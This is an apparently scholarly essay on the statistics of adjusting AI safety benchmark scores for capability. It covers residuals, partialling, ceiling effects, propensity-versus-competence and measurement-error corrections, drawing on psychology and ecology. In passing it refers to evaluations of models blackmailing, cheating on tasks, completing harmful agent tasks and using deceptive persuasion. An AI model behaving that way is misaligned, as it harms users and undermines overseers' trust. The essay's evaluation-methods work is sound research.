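Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, argued that researchers rarely need gain scores. They denied that a residual gain is a "corrected" measure of gain, since it usually discards some genuine change. They regarded it mainly as a way to pick out people who had changed more or less than expected, and were wary of it even for that. A pupil who beats the prediction may have had an unmeasured advantage, bad luck on the first test or good luck on the second, and they thought luck was very hard to rule out. The same explanations apply to a model that is unusually safe for its capability score.

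If the two scores are the only information available, Cronbach and Furby's algebra shows that the best linear estimate of each person's true residual is the ordinary residual multiplied by a constant. Correcting for unreliability therefore shrinks the gaps between people without changing their ranking, assuming that everyone comes from one population and that the tests are equally accurate for all of them. More information can change the ranking, so they preferred to predict the later score from everything known beforehand. For a language model, that might include its size or its results on other capability tests.

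Williams and Zimmerman defended gain scores in 1996, arguing that the case against these simple differences between two scores relied on misleading assumptions about the values used in the formulas. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* is critical of such differences but accepts that they are not necessarily unreliable. They become unreliable when the two tests correlate almost as highly as their reliabilities allow.

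Residual gains can also be reliable, as their defenders argue. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* used questionnaires about rumination, the habit of dwelling on negative thoughts. Their reliabilities were 0.94 before treatment and 0.95 after, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.55. The residual had a reliability of 0.90, as the formula predicts. But a safety test that correlates at 0.8 with capability is much closer to the cases that worried the critics.

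A low value can also mean that there is little true variation to find. *Beyond classical metrics* points out, for differences between scores, that even a perfect measure looks unreliable when people hardly differ in the quantity of interest. If capability accounted for nearly all the true differences in safety, residuals would be mostly noise however good the tests were. That would be worth reporting, but it wouldn't justify ranking models by their residuals. *The reliability paradox* makes a related point about psychological experiments. Researchers often select experiments in which everyone responds in much the same way, which makes them poor at distinguishing between people. Similarly, a jailbreak that works on almost every model is a solid finding but a poor basis for ranking models.

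### Residuals change when the panel changes

Tucker and colleagues noted that a plain difference between two scores depends only on that person's scores, while a score estimated by regression also depends on the group used to estimate it. They suggested that the plain difference may be more useful when people move between groups. The comparison group for language models changes with every release, because each new model is added to the panel.

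Suppose two new models, Rowan and Willow, join the six invented models from the first section. Both have a capability of 100. Rowan's safety score is 72 and Willow's is 68. Adding them changes the fitted line from 30 + 0.5C to 38 + 0.35C.

| Model | Capability score C | Safety score S | Residual, six models | Residual, eight models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ash | 40 | 56 | +6 | +4 |
| Birch | 40 | 46 | −4 | −6 |
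| Cedar | 60 | 63 | +3 | +4 |
| Elm | 60 | 53 | −7 | −6 |
| Fir | 80 | 75 | +5 | +9 |
| Larch | 80 | 67 | −3 | +1 |
| Rowan | 100 | 72 | – | −1 |
| Willow | 100 | 68 | – | −5 |

Fir overtakes Ash in the residual ranking, though nobody retrained or retested either model. The newly added models are less safe than the old line predicted, so refitting the line with them lowers the predicted safety score of every strong model.

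The gap between two models' residuals is

$$R_i-R_j=(S_i-S_j)-b\,(C_i-C_j).$$

Moving the whole line up or down changes every residual by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Changing the slope can reorder two models only if they differ in capability. Fir scores 19 points higher than Ash on safety and 40 points higher on capability, so Fir ranks above Ash whenever the slope is below 19/40, or 0.475. A publisher could report this threshold for the top few models so that readers can judge how secure the order is.

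A simple remedy is to keep the panel of models fixed, publish the equation of the line with a date, and score later models against it. Old residuals then don't change, and models scored years apart can be compared. Taori and colleagues similarly fitted their baseline only to standard image classifiers. But the models that people care about most will soon be more capable than any in the panel.

### Frontier models and the choice of curve

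Suppose the capability score has no upper limit, and a new model, Juniper, scores 120 on capability and 87 out of 100 on safety. The six original models have capability scores from 40 to 80, so Juniper's expected safety score depends on how the researcher extends the pattern beyond that range.

The straight line gives 30 + 0.5 × 120 = 90. A logistic curve, which levels off as it approaches 100, may be more sensible for a percentage. Fitting a line to the log-odds of the six safety scores gives

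$$\hat S=\frac{100}{1+e^{\,0.871-0.0216\,C}}.$$

Between capabilities of 40 and 80, this curve and the straight line never differ by more than half a point, so the six models can't show which is right. At 120, the line predicts a safety score of 90 and the curve predicts 85. Juniper's score is 3 points below the line's prediction and 2 points above the curve's.

Either way, the prediction is very uncertain. For a straight line fitted to n models, the 95% prediction interval at capability C₀ is

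$$\hat S_0\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(C_0-\bar C)^2}{\sum(C-\bar C)^2}},$$

where s is the typical scatter around the line, and t is the multiplier for a small sample. The last term under the root grows with the distance from the middle of the panel. Here s is 6 and t is 2.78.

| Method | Expected result for Juniper | 95% prediction interval | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight line | 90 | 59 to 121 | −3 |
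| Logistic curve | 85 | 60 to 95 | +2 |
| Rank regression with Juniper included | place 6.8 of 7 | – | +0.2 places |

The straight line's interval extends to impossible scores above 100, which suggests that the line describes scores poorly at that capability. Even with 24 models spread and scattered in the same way, the interval would still be 90 ± 16. Each interval also assumes that its curve is correct and that the models are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. We cannot tell from a residual of −3 or +2 whether Juniper is unusual.

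Using ranks avoids the need to choose a curve, but it discards the distances between scores. Juniper would have a capability rank of 7 whether it scored 81 or 120, and a safety rank of 7 with any score above Fir's 75. Its residual of +0.2 places is the highest it could get. In a panel of 20 models where safety and capability ranks correlate at 0.8, the most capable model has an expected safety rank of 18.1, so its residual can be no higher than +1.9 places but can be as low as -17.1.

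Researchers sometimes include the new model when they fit the line, which hides unusual behavior because a model far from the others pulls the line toward itself. If Juniper were included, its residual would shrink to 29% of its residual from a line fitted to the other six models. A safety score of 60, which is 30 points below that line, would then give a residual of only −9. Researchers should therefore fit the line to the other models only.

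### Ceilings on the safety test

A safety test with a maximum score limits how far a strong model can score above its predicted value. If the line predicts 95 out of 100, the residual can't exceed +5. If it predicts 105, as ours does at a capability of 150, every residual is negative, and even a perfect score gets −5. The logistic curve predicts 91 at that capability, so a perfect score gets about +9, and the choice of curve determines whether its residual is positive or negative.

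Strong models already reach such ceilings. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark that scores refusals of risky requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had a mean safety score of 1.00, while the other models ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Its modernized prompts were harder on average than those of the 2024 version and spread out the scores of the weaker refusers. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.20 points, but the two leaders scored 1.00 on both versions.

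When several models share the top safety score, any adjustment that uses a line that rises with capability ranks them in reverse order of capability, because their residuals differ only by the amount subtracted. Wang and colleagues found a ceiling when they used a single jailbreak template, which 11 of 22 models resisted on every request. A capability-adjusted ranking of those 11 would have contained no information about their safety.

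They then averaged results over three templates, which left no model at the ceiling and raised the capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm safety from 0.50 to 0.72. This is consistent with the ceiling having hidden real differences, though the additional templates also changed what the test measured. When models reach a ceiling, using a harder test is generally better than fitting a different curve, because no curve can recover differences the test didn't record.

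### Using residuals in a second regression

Many researchers who compute residuals want to explain them. They might ask whether models with more refusal training, or from larger safety teams, tend to lie above the line. If they regress safety on capability, save the residuals, and regress those on the variable of interest, Z, they will get the wrong coefficient unless Z is unrelated to capability.

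The residuals R have no correlation with capability, so they can covary only with the part of Z that is also unrelated to capability. But the second regression divides that covariance by the variance of the whole of Z. Only a share 1 − r² of that variance is unrelated to capability, where r is now the correlation between Z and the capability score. The result is

$$\gamma_{\text{two-step}}=(1-r_{ZC}^2)\,\gamma,$$

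where γ is the coefficient from a regression that includes Z and capability together. If Z correlates at 0.6 with capability, the two-step coefficient is 64% of γ.

The six invented models illustrate the error. Ash and Cedar, which had extra refusal training, have an average residual of +4.5, and the other four average −2.25. The two-step estimate of the training effect is therefore 6.75 points, while multiple regression gave 8.3 in the first section. Training and capability have a squared correlation of 0.1875 in this panel, and 8.3 × (1 − 0.1875) is about 6.75. The two trained models are among the less capable ones, so their good safety scores flatten the line fitted in the first regression, and the residuals contain only part of the training effect.

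The error always shrinks the estimate when there is one explanatory variable, but with two it can also produce a spurious effect. Suppose refusal training and the amount of coding data each correlate at 0.6 with capability and are otherwise unrelated to each other, and only refusal training affects safety. With all variables standardized, regressing the residuals on both gives refusal training 74% of its true effect and gives coding data a negative coefficient about 26% as large as that true effect. An analyst with a large panel would then wrongly report that coding data makes models less safe.

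Ecologists also use the two-step method, for example to compare the weights of two groups of animals after adjusting for body length. García-Berthou's *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) found that 8% of the papers published in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999, and 2% of those in *Ecology*, compared groups using residuals. Freckleton's paper of the same title (2002) showed that regressing residuals gives biased estimates when the explanatory variables are correlated, and that multiple regression avoids this bias.

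Accountants rely on residuals even more directly. For example, they estimate a company's "discretionary accruals", the part of its accounting adjustments that business conditions don't predict, and then look for what explains them. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, showed that this usual two-step procedure biases the coefficients and their standard errors. They found significant bias in many of the four common research settings they examined. In a follow-up, *On the Use of Residuals as Dependent Variables*, they explain that the procedure can produce false findings and miss real ones.

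The remedy is to estimate everything in one regression:

$$S=a+bC+\gamma Z+\varepsilon.$$

This regression estimates the slope for capability and the effect of Z together, so neither estimate is biased by omitting the other variable. Adjusting Z for capability too, as in the first section, gives the same γ, but its standard error will be slightly too small unless the researcher accounts for having estimated the slope in the first step. Cronbach and Furby similarly recommended that researchers studying which pupils benefit most from a course regress the later score directly on the earlier measures instead of using gain scores.

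Wang and colleagues avoid this error by reporting partial correlations, which adjust both variables for capability. Adjusting only the safety score gives a smaller value, the part correlation. It equals the partial correlation multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between Z and capability. This factor is 0.8 when r is 0.6.

However, the paper's comparison of developers adjusts only the safety ranks for capability. Developers also differ in average capability, so the fitted slope absorbed some of the differences between them. A one-step analysis would probably attribute more of the remaining variation to organization, so the two-step error is unlikely to explain the paper's finding that developers differ.

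## What a safety score means once capability has been removed

Suppose that both tests were free of error and the panel of models were ideal. The residual might still not measure what the safety test was meant to measure. Take a test whose score is the sum of two things: how well a model recognizes disguised harmful requests, G, and how unwilling it is to help once it recognizes them, W. If G rises in an exact straight line with capability and W has nothing to do with capability, adjusting for true capability gives

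$$S = G + W, \qquad R = W-\bar W.$$

The residual no longer reflects recognition at all. This suits a researcher studying unwillingness, but a developer who wants a model that doesn't help criminals needs both recognition and unwillingness. If G has a variance of 64 across models and W a variance of 36, the residual keeps only 36% of the variance in the original score. Better tests wouldn't recover the rest, because the adjustment is meant to remove it.

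### What psychologists found when they removed one trait from another

Psychologists call this kind of adjustment partialling. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, argue that its most underappreciated danger is that nobody knows what the remaining variable measures. How much a variable changes depends first on the overlap. If two scores correlate at r, the correlation between one of them and its own residual is

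$$\mathrm{corr}(S,R)=\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

This is 0.995 when r is 0.1, 0.87 when r is 0.5, and 0.44 when r is 0.9. For the last, the paper gives 0.316, which doesn't follow from its formula.

The data came from 696 men in a minimum-security prison and covered three instruments, each with two related scales. An aggression questionnaire separates proactive aggression, such as using force to get money, from reactive aggression, such as hitting someone after being teased. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which interviewers fill in, separates a callous, selfish personality (Factor 1) from an unstable, antisocial way of life (Factor 2). A second psychopathy questionnaire has a similar division.

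Lynam and colleagues estimated each scale's relations with 14 or 16 other measures, mostly of personality, before and after removing what the scale shared with its partner. They compared the two lists using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the lists are identical and falls when their coefficients differ in pattern or size. The third column of the table shows the formula above applied to the correlations in their sample.

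| Scale | Correlation with partner scale | Correlation with own residual | Similarity of relations before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proactive aggression | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Reactive aggression | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Psychopathy Checklist, Factor 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Psychopathy Checklist, Factor 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Second questionnaire, callousness | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
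| Second questionnaire, impulsivity | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Before partialling, the two aggression scales related to the other measures in almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.98, but afterwards the similarity was 0.02. Each original scale therefore resembled its partner more than it resembled its own residual. Partialling also changed how the questions within a scale correlated with one another. For proactive aggression, the similarity between the item correlations before and after partialling was −0.42.

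Each of the two factors of the Psychopathy Checklist correlates at 0.87 with its residual, yet Factor 2 kept nearly all its relations with other measures while Factor 1 lost most of them. A safety score can likewise correlate highly with its capability-adjusted version even though the two predict different things.

For Factor 1, 13 of 16 relations changed significantly, and five of them reversed. Men who scored high on the original scale were slightly but not significantly more fearless and more reactively aggressive than others, while those who scored high on the residual were significantly less fearless and less reactively aggressive. The coefficient for reactive aggression went from 0.19 to −0.36.

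Lynam and colleagues suggest that this may happen partly because Factor 1 combines a quick temper and a lack of anxiety, opposite tendencies that cancel out in the original score. Factor 2 contains only the emotionally unstable side, so removing Factor 2 leaves the calm side. Something similar could happen with a safety test if capability helps models both recognize harm and carry it out.

These cases were deliberately hard. The scales in each pair came from the same instrument, and one scale had an internal consistency of only 0.47, so measurement error probably contributed to the changes. Lynam and colleagues say that models designed to remove item-level error gave consistent results, but they do not include those results in the paper.

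They still considered partialling fairly straightforward when the variables are internally consistent and only weakly or moderately correlated. Two of the three later took a stricter view. In *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) conclude from a review and two simulations that partialling is ill-advised with rare exceptions, and that researchers should define and measure constructs so that partialling is unnecessary. The milder position seems more defensible for describing models, but it helps little, because a safety test that correlates weakly with capability barely needs adjusting.

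### Underachievers and cognitive reserve

Giving a residual the name of a trait makes it easy to forget that it is a residual. School psychologists used to predict pupils' achievement from intelligence tests and call those who fell short *underachievers* and those who did better *overachievers*. The words suggest laziness and hard work. But if both tests are perfect, the two scores are normally distributed, and a school labels every pupil who falls more than one standard deviation of the residuals below the prediction, about 16% of pupils will be called underachievers, even if they all work as hard as possible.

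Anne Anastasi made this objection in 1976, according to Murray's encyclopedia entry *Underachievers*. Because no two tests correlate perfectly, comparing them will always label some pupils underachievers. Robert Thorndike had warned in 1963 against assuming from an IQ score that a pupil should reach a particular level. Murray adds that teachers' assessments often reflect neatness and good behavior, so a tidy pupil could be labeled an overachiever without learning more. Ziegler, Ziegler and Stoeger (2012), in *Shortcomings of the IQ-based construct of Underachievement*, treat underachievement "not as a real quality of a person but as a theoretically grounded attribution."

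Dementia research has a more recent version of the problem. Some people keep a good memory despite considerable brain damage, which researchers attribute to *cognitive reserve* or *resilience*. Researchers often measure it by predicting memory from brain scans and taking the residual. *General and domain-specific cognitive reserve, mild cognitive impairment, and dementia risk* defends this approach because it gives each person a score that can change over time and might serve as an outcome in clinical trials. However, *Measuring Resilience and Resistance in Aging and Alzheimer Disease Using Residual Methods* objects that the score is an error term, which contains everything researchers cannot yet measure and include in the model. A person's resilience score also changes when researchers measure brain shrinkage differently, much as an AI model's residual changes with the capability composite.

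Elman, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience*, tested the idea on 839 people with signs of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. They predicted memory from the volume of the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory depends on. The two correlated at 0.56, which is strong for this field, but the "resilience" residual still correlated at 0.83 with the original memory score. The formula above gives the same value, √(1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.83.

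Elman and colleagues regard this as a failure, because whether people are resilient should not depend on how good their memory is in absolute terms. That standard seems too strict. If something protects memory, people who have it will remember better, so even a perfect measure of it would correlate with memory.

The argument about prediction is more convincing. The residual was strongly related to later memory decline, but so was the original memory score. The coefficient for the residual on its own was identical to the coefficient for memory in a regression that included both memory and hippocampal volume, so calling the residual "resilience" added no information to the two measurements.

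Controlling for the original score as well doesn't fix the problem with the residual. Among people with equal memory scores, a higher residual only means a smaller hippocampus. Similarly, when models tie at the top of a safety test, their residuals differ only because their capability scores differ.

Many capability-adjusted safety scores must stay close to the raw ones for the same reason. In Wang and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, safety correlated at −0.44 with capability in the original panel, so the adjusted score would correlate at about 0.90 with the raw one. If the adjusted score predicted good behavior elsewhere, the next step would be to check whether the raw score predicted it just as well.

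Elman and colleagues recommend testing specific influences instead of naming whatever remains. For example, does education weaken the relation between brain damage and memory? The equivalent for language models, with T for extra refusal training, is

$$S=a+bC+cT+d\,(C\times T)+\varepsilon.$$

Here d is how much the effect of refusal training changes with each additional point of capability. A claim about d is therefore about refusal training, which researchers can define and vary, rather than about leftover safety whose source is unspecified.

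### Failed attempts that count as safe

Some safety scores partly measure competence by definition. Each harmful task in AgentHarm has a list of grading criteria, such as whether the agent carried out a particular step. Wang and colleagues calculate a safety score by subtracting the average share of criteria that an agent meets from 1. An agent that attempts every task but meets only 11% of the criteria scores 0.89, the same as an agent that refuses 89% of the tasks and completes the others perfectly. The official scorer records refusals separately, but this safety score does not use that record.

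Llama-3.1-8B had exactly this score, the highest among the 18 models with results on all three main benchmarks, yet it was one of the weakest, at 30.4% on GPQA. The much stronger o3-mini scored 0.77. Incompetence may partly explain Llama-3.1-8B's score, since many of its InjecAgent runs were unusable. But weakness alone doesn't produce a good score. Mistral-Nemo was weaker still on GPQA, at 28.0%, and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm safety.

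Adjusting for capability would not fix this. The rank correlation between GPQA and AgentHarm safety, calculated from the published scores of those 18 models, is only about 0.12. Subtracting the part of safety that GPQA predicts would therefore leave the ranking almost unchanged, with Llama-3.1-8B still first. Competence may still affect the score despite the low correlation. Capable models may refuse more often but also get further on harmful tasks when they don't refuse, and these two effects can cancel.

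Persuasion tests have a similar problem. Suppose two models each use deceptive arguments in half of their conversations. When they do, one shifts people's opinions by 2 points and the other by 10, and their other conversations have no effect. Their average effects are 1 point and 5 points, although they deceive equally often. Honest arguments also change minds, so a model can score as more persuasive without manipulating anyone.

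### Propensity times competence

Write p for a model's propensity, here the share of harmful tasks it attempts, and k for its competence, the share of those attempts that succeed. The harm that a completion score records is then

$$H=p\,k.$$

If two models differ in propensity by 0.2 and both have a competence of 0.4, their observed harm differs by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If both have a competence of 0.8, it differs by 0.16.

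The next table has four invented models. We assume that the capability score measures k perfectly. Higher values of H are worse.

| Model | Propensity p | Competence k | Observed harm H | Predicted H | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aspen | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Hornbeam | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.04 |
| Linden | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Poplar | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | +0.08 |

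Aspen and Linden attempt harmful tasks equally often, but Linden looks twice as restrained after adjustment. Poplar looks twice as reckless as Hornbeam, again with the same propensity. The fitted line is 0.4k, where 0.4 is the average propensity, so each residual equals

$$R=k\,(p-0.4).$$

The residual still depends on competence, which multiplies the propensity the researcher wanted to isolate. In a large panel like this one, strong models would tend to rank at the top and bottom by residual and weak models in the middle, whatever their propensities.

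Adjusting for capability gives a worse result if more capable models are more reluctant to attempt harmful tasks. A model with a propensity of 0.8 and a competence of 0.4 has a harm score of 0.32, and so does one with a propensity of 0.4 and a competence of 0.8. In a panel of such models, harm scores don't vary with capability, so the adjustment subtracts nothing. Every residual is zero, even though some models attempt twice as many harmful tasks as others.

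Dividing observed harm H by competence k would recover the propensity p exactly. Subtracting log k from log H would also work, since log H = log p + log k, but log H is undefined for a model that did no harm. Both methods require k to measure competence at the harmful tasks, and an exam such as GPQA is a poor substitute. Division is also unstable for weak models. At a competence of 0.05, one more success in 100 tasks raises the estimated propensity by 0.2.

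### Scoring attempts and successes separately

It is usually better to record whether the model tried. Suppose two agents each face 100 harmful tasks.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks attempted | 80 | 20 |
| Tasks completed | 16 | 16 |
| Safety score based on completion | 84% | 84% |
| Attempt rate | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate among attempts | 20% | 80% |

These agents get the same completion score, but they call for different responses. If an upgrade raised the first agent's success rate to 80% without changing its willingness, that agent would complete 64 of the tasks. The second agent could never complete more than 20 unless it also became more willing.

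Some recent evaluations of agents distinguish attempts from successes. Wang and colleagues mention WASP, a 2025 benchmark that separates an attacker's partial progress from completed attacks. CheatBench counts attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed. A manipulation test could do the same by having graders look for deceptive tactics in the messages and measuring any change of opinion separately.

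Partial progress isn't quite the same as an attempt, though. An agent that stops halfway through an attack may have lacked the skill to continue, or it may have recognized the problem and backed out, and a benchmark needs a rule for telling these apart. Researchers also can't count every response that isn't a refusal as an attempt, because the fine-tuned models that answered harmful prompts with a single character were not refusing or attempting the task.

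The success rate covers only the tasks that a model attempted. If a model refuses the most serious requests and those are also the hardest, its success rate will overstate its competence. Harmless versions of the same tasks, like the capability-twin tasks in *V³AST-Bench*, avoid this problem because nearly every model should attempt them.

An attempt rate also depends partly on capability, because a model can only take an opportunity it notices. The older models in CheatBench found fewer opportunities to cheat. Scoring noticing, trying and succeeding separately would address this, but it would require more grading and leave fewer observations at each stage.

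### When removing capability is reasonable

It is still reasonable to ask whether a safety test predicts anything that a capability test doesn't. Psychologists call this *incremental validity*. Suppose safe behavior in actual use correlates at 0.5 with a capability score and at 0.6 with a safety test, and the two scores correlate at 0.7. Capability alone then accounts for 25% of the variance in behavior, and both scores together account for 37%. The additional 12 percentage points justify using the safety test, and nobody has to decide what its residual measures. Lynam and colleagues agree that partialling causes little difficulty when prediction is the only aim.

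In a 1941 study of pilots by Paul Horst, a test of mechanical ability predicted flying performance better once the regression also included verbal ability. The mechanical test had written instructions, so its scores partly reflected reading ability, which had little to do with flying. Including verbal ability in the regression corrected for this. Likewise, if a safety test requires a strict output format that some models can't follow, adjusting for formatting skill improves the score. This justification depends on knowing which unwanted ability affects the score, and "general capability" is too broad to identify it.

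Researchers can also check an adjusted score against behavior outside the test. For cognitive reserve, Elman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with higher residuals had a lower risk of dementia. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because doctors diagnose dementia partly from cognitive tests and the residual is still largely a memory score. A convincing check would use an outcome that doesn't overlap with the original test and compare how well the adjusted and raw scores predict it.

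In their audit, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and jailbreak safety after adjusting for capability. The correlation barely changed when they used refusal rates instead of the completion score, which suggests that models' unwillingness to do harmful tasks accounts for much of it.

The second check used τ²-bench, which tests whether agents can complete ordinary multi-step tasks, in this case for a retailer. If models did well on AgentHarm mainly because they were bad at using tools, they should also have failed these tasks, making the adjusted correlation negative. Wang and colleagues detected no association between any of the three main safety scores and τ²-bench success after adjusting for capability. But the interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to +0.23, and the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so poor tool use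 may still explain a good part of the AgentHarm ranking.

### Adjusted safety and actual risk

A model can be much safer than expected for its capability and still be the most dangerous one available. Suppose a line fitted to many models predicts that a small model will complete 5% of harmful tasks and a large one 60%, but the small model completes 10% and the large one 40%. After adjustment, the large model scores 20 percentage points better than expected and the small one 5 points worse, even though the large model completes four times as many harmful tasks.

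Some safety tests measure knowledge or skills that are themselves dangerous. The test of hazardous biological knowledge that Ren and colleagues examined correlated at −0.875 with capability, so its residual would correlate at only about 0.48 with the original score. A high residual might usefully identify a developer that successfully filtered dangerous material out of its training data, but it doesn't measure how much the model could teach someone who wanted to make a weapon.

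The raw score also has limits as a measure of risk. Counting a failed attempt as safe makes sense when measuring the harm from a single run, since a failed attack may hurt nobody. But people can try again, and an agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, while an agent that always refuses never succeeds. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs the raw rate of harm under repeated attempts, whatever the model's residual is.

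## Corrections for measurement error and designs that rely less on adjustment

Statisticians have several ways to remove the bias caused by random error in a capability score. These methods all need information beyond one safety score and one capability score per model, such as the reliability of the capability score or a second measurement with independent errors. When that information is poor, researchers can sometimes avoid adjusting for capability by changing one thing about a model and keeping the rest the same.

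### Spearman's correction

Random error in a capability score multiplies its correlation with any other variable by √λ. Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation divides by √λ to undo this. The corrected partial correlation between two safety tests is

$$r_{SJ\cdot\theta}=\frac{r_{SJ}-r_{SC}\,r_{JC}/\lambda}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2/\lambda)(1-r_{JC}^2/\lambda)}}.$$

Take the two tests from the second section that are related only through capability. They correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.716 with the capability score, so the product r_SC r_JC is 0.512 before rounding. If we assume a reliability of 0.9, the corrected value is

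$$\frac{0.64-0.512/0.9}{1-0.512/0.9}=\frac{0.071}{0.431}\approx 0.16.$$

| Assumed reliability λ | Implied correlation of each test with true capability | Corrected partial correlation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | −0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | −1.45 (impossible) |

The same data can therefore support a shared safe disposition, no relation, or a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, depending on the assumed reliability, which can't be calculated from the three correlations. Researchers should report the result for a range of reliabilities instead of choosing one. A split-half estimate can be the top of the range, because it doesn't account for errors that both halves share. The correlation between scores from different prompts and test software is a better guide to the bottom.

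The partial correlation changes sign when

$$\lambda=\frac{r_{SC}\,r_{JC}}{r_{SJ}},$$

which is 0.8 here. Random error in the safety tests doesn't move this point, although it does affect the size of the result. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9, correcting for that as well changes +0.16 to +0.21 and −0.34 to −0.54.

With 20 models, the correction also makes the estimate much less precise. Even if we knew λ was exactly 0.8, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the uncorrected estimate. We also wouldn't know λ exactly: if two runs of a capability test correlate at 0.8 across 20 independent models, the 95% interval for that correlation is 0.55 to 0.92, which covers nearly every row of the table.

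A regression slope is simpler to correct, since one only has to divide it by λ. In the second section, Hazel, Maple, Oak and Pine had a fitted slope of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8, so the corrected slope is 0.5, the true value. The corrected line is 30 + 0.5C, and the four residuals become +5, −5, +5 and −5. The residuals now average zero within both the strong pair and the weak pair, which removes the bias between the groups. But all four residuals should be zero, and their variance has risen from 20 to 25. Correcting the slope improves comparisons between groups of models, but it doesn't make a ranking of individual models trustworthy, because it doesn't remove the luck in each model's capability score.

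### Lord's correction for group comparisons

Frederic Lord published a method in 1960 for comparing two groups when the control variable contains error. It uses two measurements of the control for every member of both groups:

1. Compute the covariance between the two capability scores within each group. Independent errors don't covary, so this estimates the variance of true capability.
2. Divide the covariance between the outcome and the capability score by that number. This gives the corrected slope.
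3. Use the corrected slope to adjust the difference between the groups' averages.

In the earlier example, family A had an average capability score of 60 and the other family had 40. Family A misbehaved 10 points more often, and the ordinary adjustment wrongly left 2 of those points. If two capability tests have a covariance of 80 within families, and misbehavior has a covariance of 40 with each test, the corrected slope is 40/80 = 0.5 and the adjusted difference is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0.

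Lord's significance test requires a large sample. With ten models per family, and misbehavior that varies by 10 points between equally capable models, the adjusted difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The correction is worth making because it removes a bias in a known direction, but 20 models are too few to show whether it worked.

The second measurement must also have its own errors, so it needs a different prompt as well as different questions.

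### Structural equation models

A structural equation model estimates the measurement error and the relation of interest together. It treats true capability as an unobserved variable that influences several benchmark scores, and uses the correlations between those scores to estimate the error in each. A researcher who has only one capability score must assume its reliability, λ. Westfall and Yarkoni explain how to do this by fixing the error variance at (1 − λ) times the variance of the score. For example, a score with a variance of 100 and an assumed reliability of 0.8 would have an error variance of 20.

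They recommend repeating the analysis over a range of reliabilities, and they illustrate why with two personality questionnaires that might predict illegal drug use. Both questionnaires measure agreeableness, and the two measures each predicted drug use independently of the other only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. The reliabilities estimated from the individual questions were 0.73 and 0.79, so the data didn't support two separate traits. The questionnaires' two measures of neuroticism both remained significant predictors at any reliability of 0.5 or more, which is a much safer result. Each model had a reliability below which it either failed to produce an estimate or produced impossible correlations, as in the last row of the table above.

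As the control variable gets noisier, a structural equation model correctly gives larger standard errors instead of the false positives that ordinary regression produces, but it then needs more data. The next table gives the sample sizes that Westfall and Yarkoni found necessary to detect a true partial correlation 80% of the time when the control is a strong confounder.

| True partial correlation | Perfect control | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
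|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

With a weak confounder, a reliability of 0.8 did almost no harm. But 20 models are too few in every case. Even with capability measured without error, 20 independent models give an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it is about 0.6 or larger.

Estimating capability from several benchmarks avoids having to assume a reliability, but the statistical model then treats any variance the benchmarks don't share as error. If all benchmarks correlated at 0.68, Epoch AI's median for pairs from different categories, and reflected one underlying capability equally, the model would treat 32% of each benchmark's variance as error. Some of that 32% reflects real skill at coding or mathematics, which a safety test may depend on.

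### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, estimates the effect of measurement error by adding more of it. The researcher adds random noise to the capability scores, repeats the analysis many times, and averages the results. After doing this for several amounts of noise, the researcher fits a curve to the averages and extends it back to zero measurement error.

For the two safety tests at a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation starts at 0.26. Adding as much noise as the score already contains raises it to 0.37, and adding twice as much raises it to 0.43. A quadratic curve through these three points gives 0.10 at zero error. The right answer is zero, so SIMEX removes more than half of the bias here. Some bias remains because the true relation between the partial correlation and the amount of error isn't quadratic.

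SIMEX works with almost any analysis, including rank methods that have no simple correction formula, but the researcher still needs to know how much error the score contains. Repeating the simulation averages out the noise that SIMEX adds, but it does not reduce the sampling error from using a sample of 20 models.

Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, used SIMEX to correct for measurement error in a language model's ratings. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers from research interviews on qualities such as clarity and relevance, and on how much each answer contributed to the study's published findings. Relevance to the research question was the best predictor of that contribution, with a standardized coefficient of 0.536, while clarity had a coefficient of 0.001. Noisy ratings could have hidden an effect of clarity, so they ran SIMEX using a measure of agreement between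 the model and human raters as the reliability. Clarity was still not significant.

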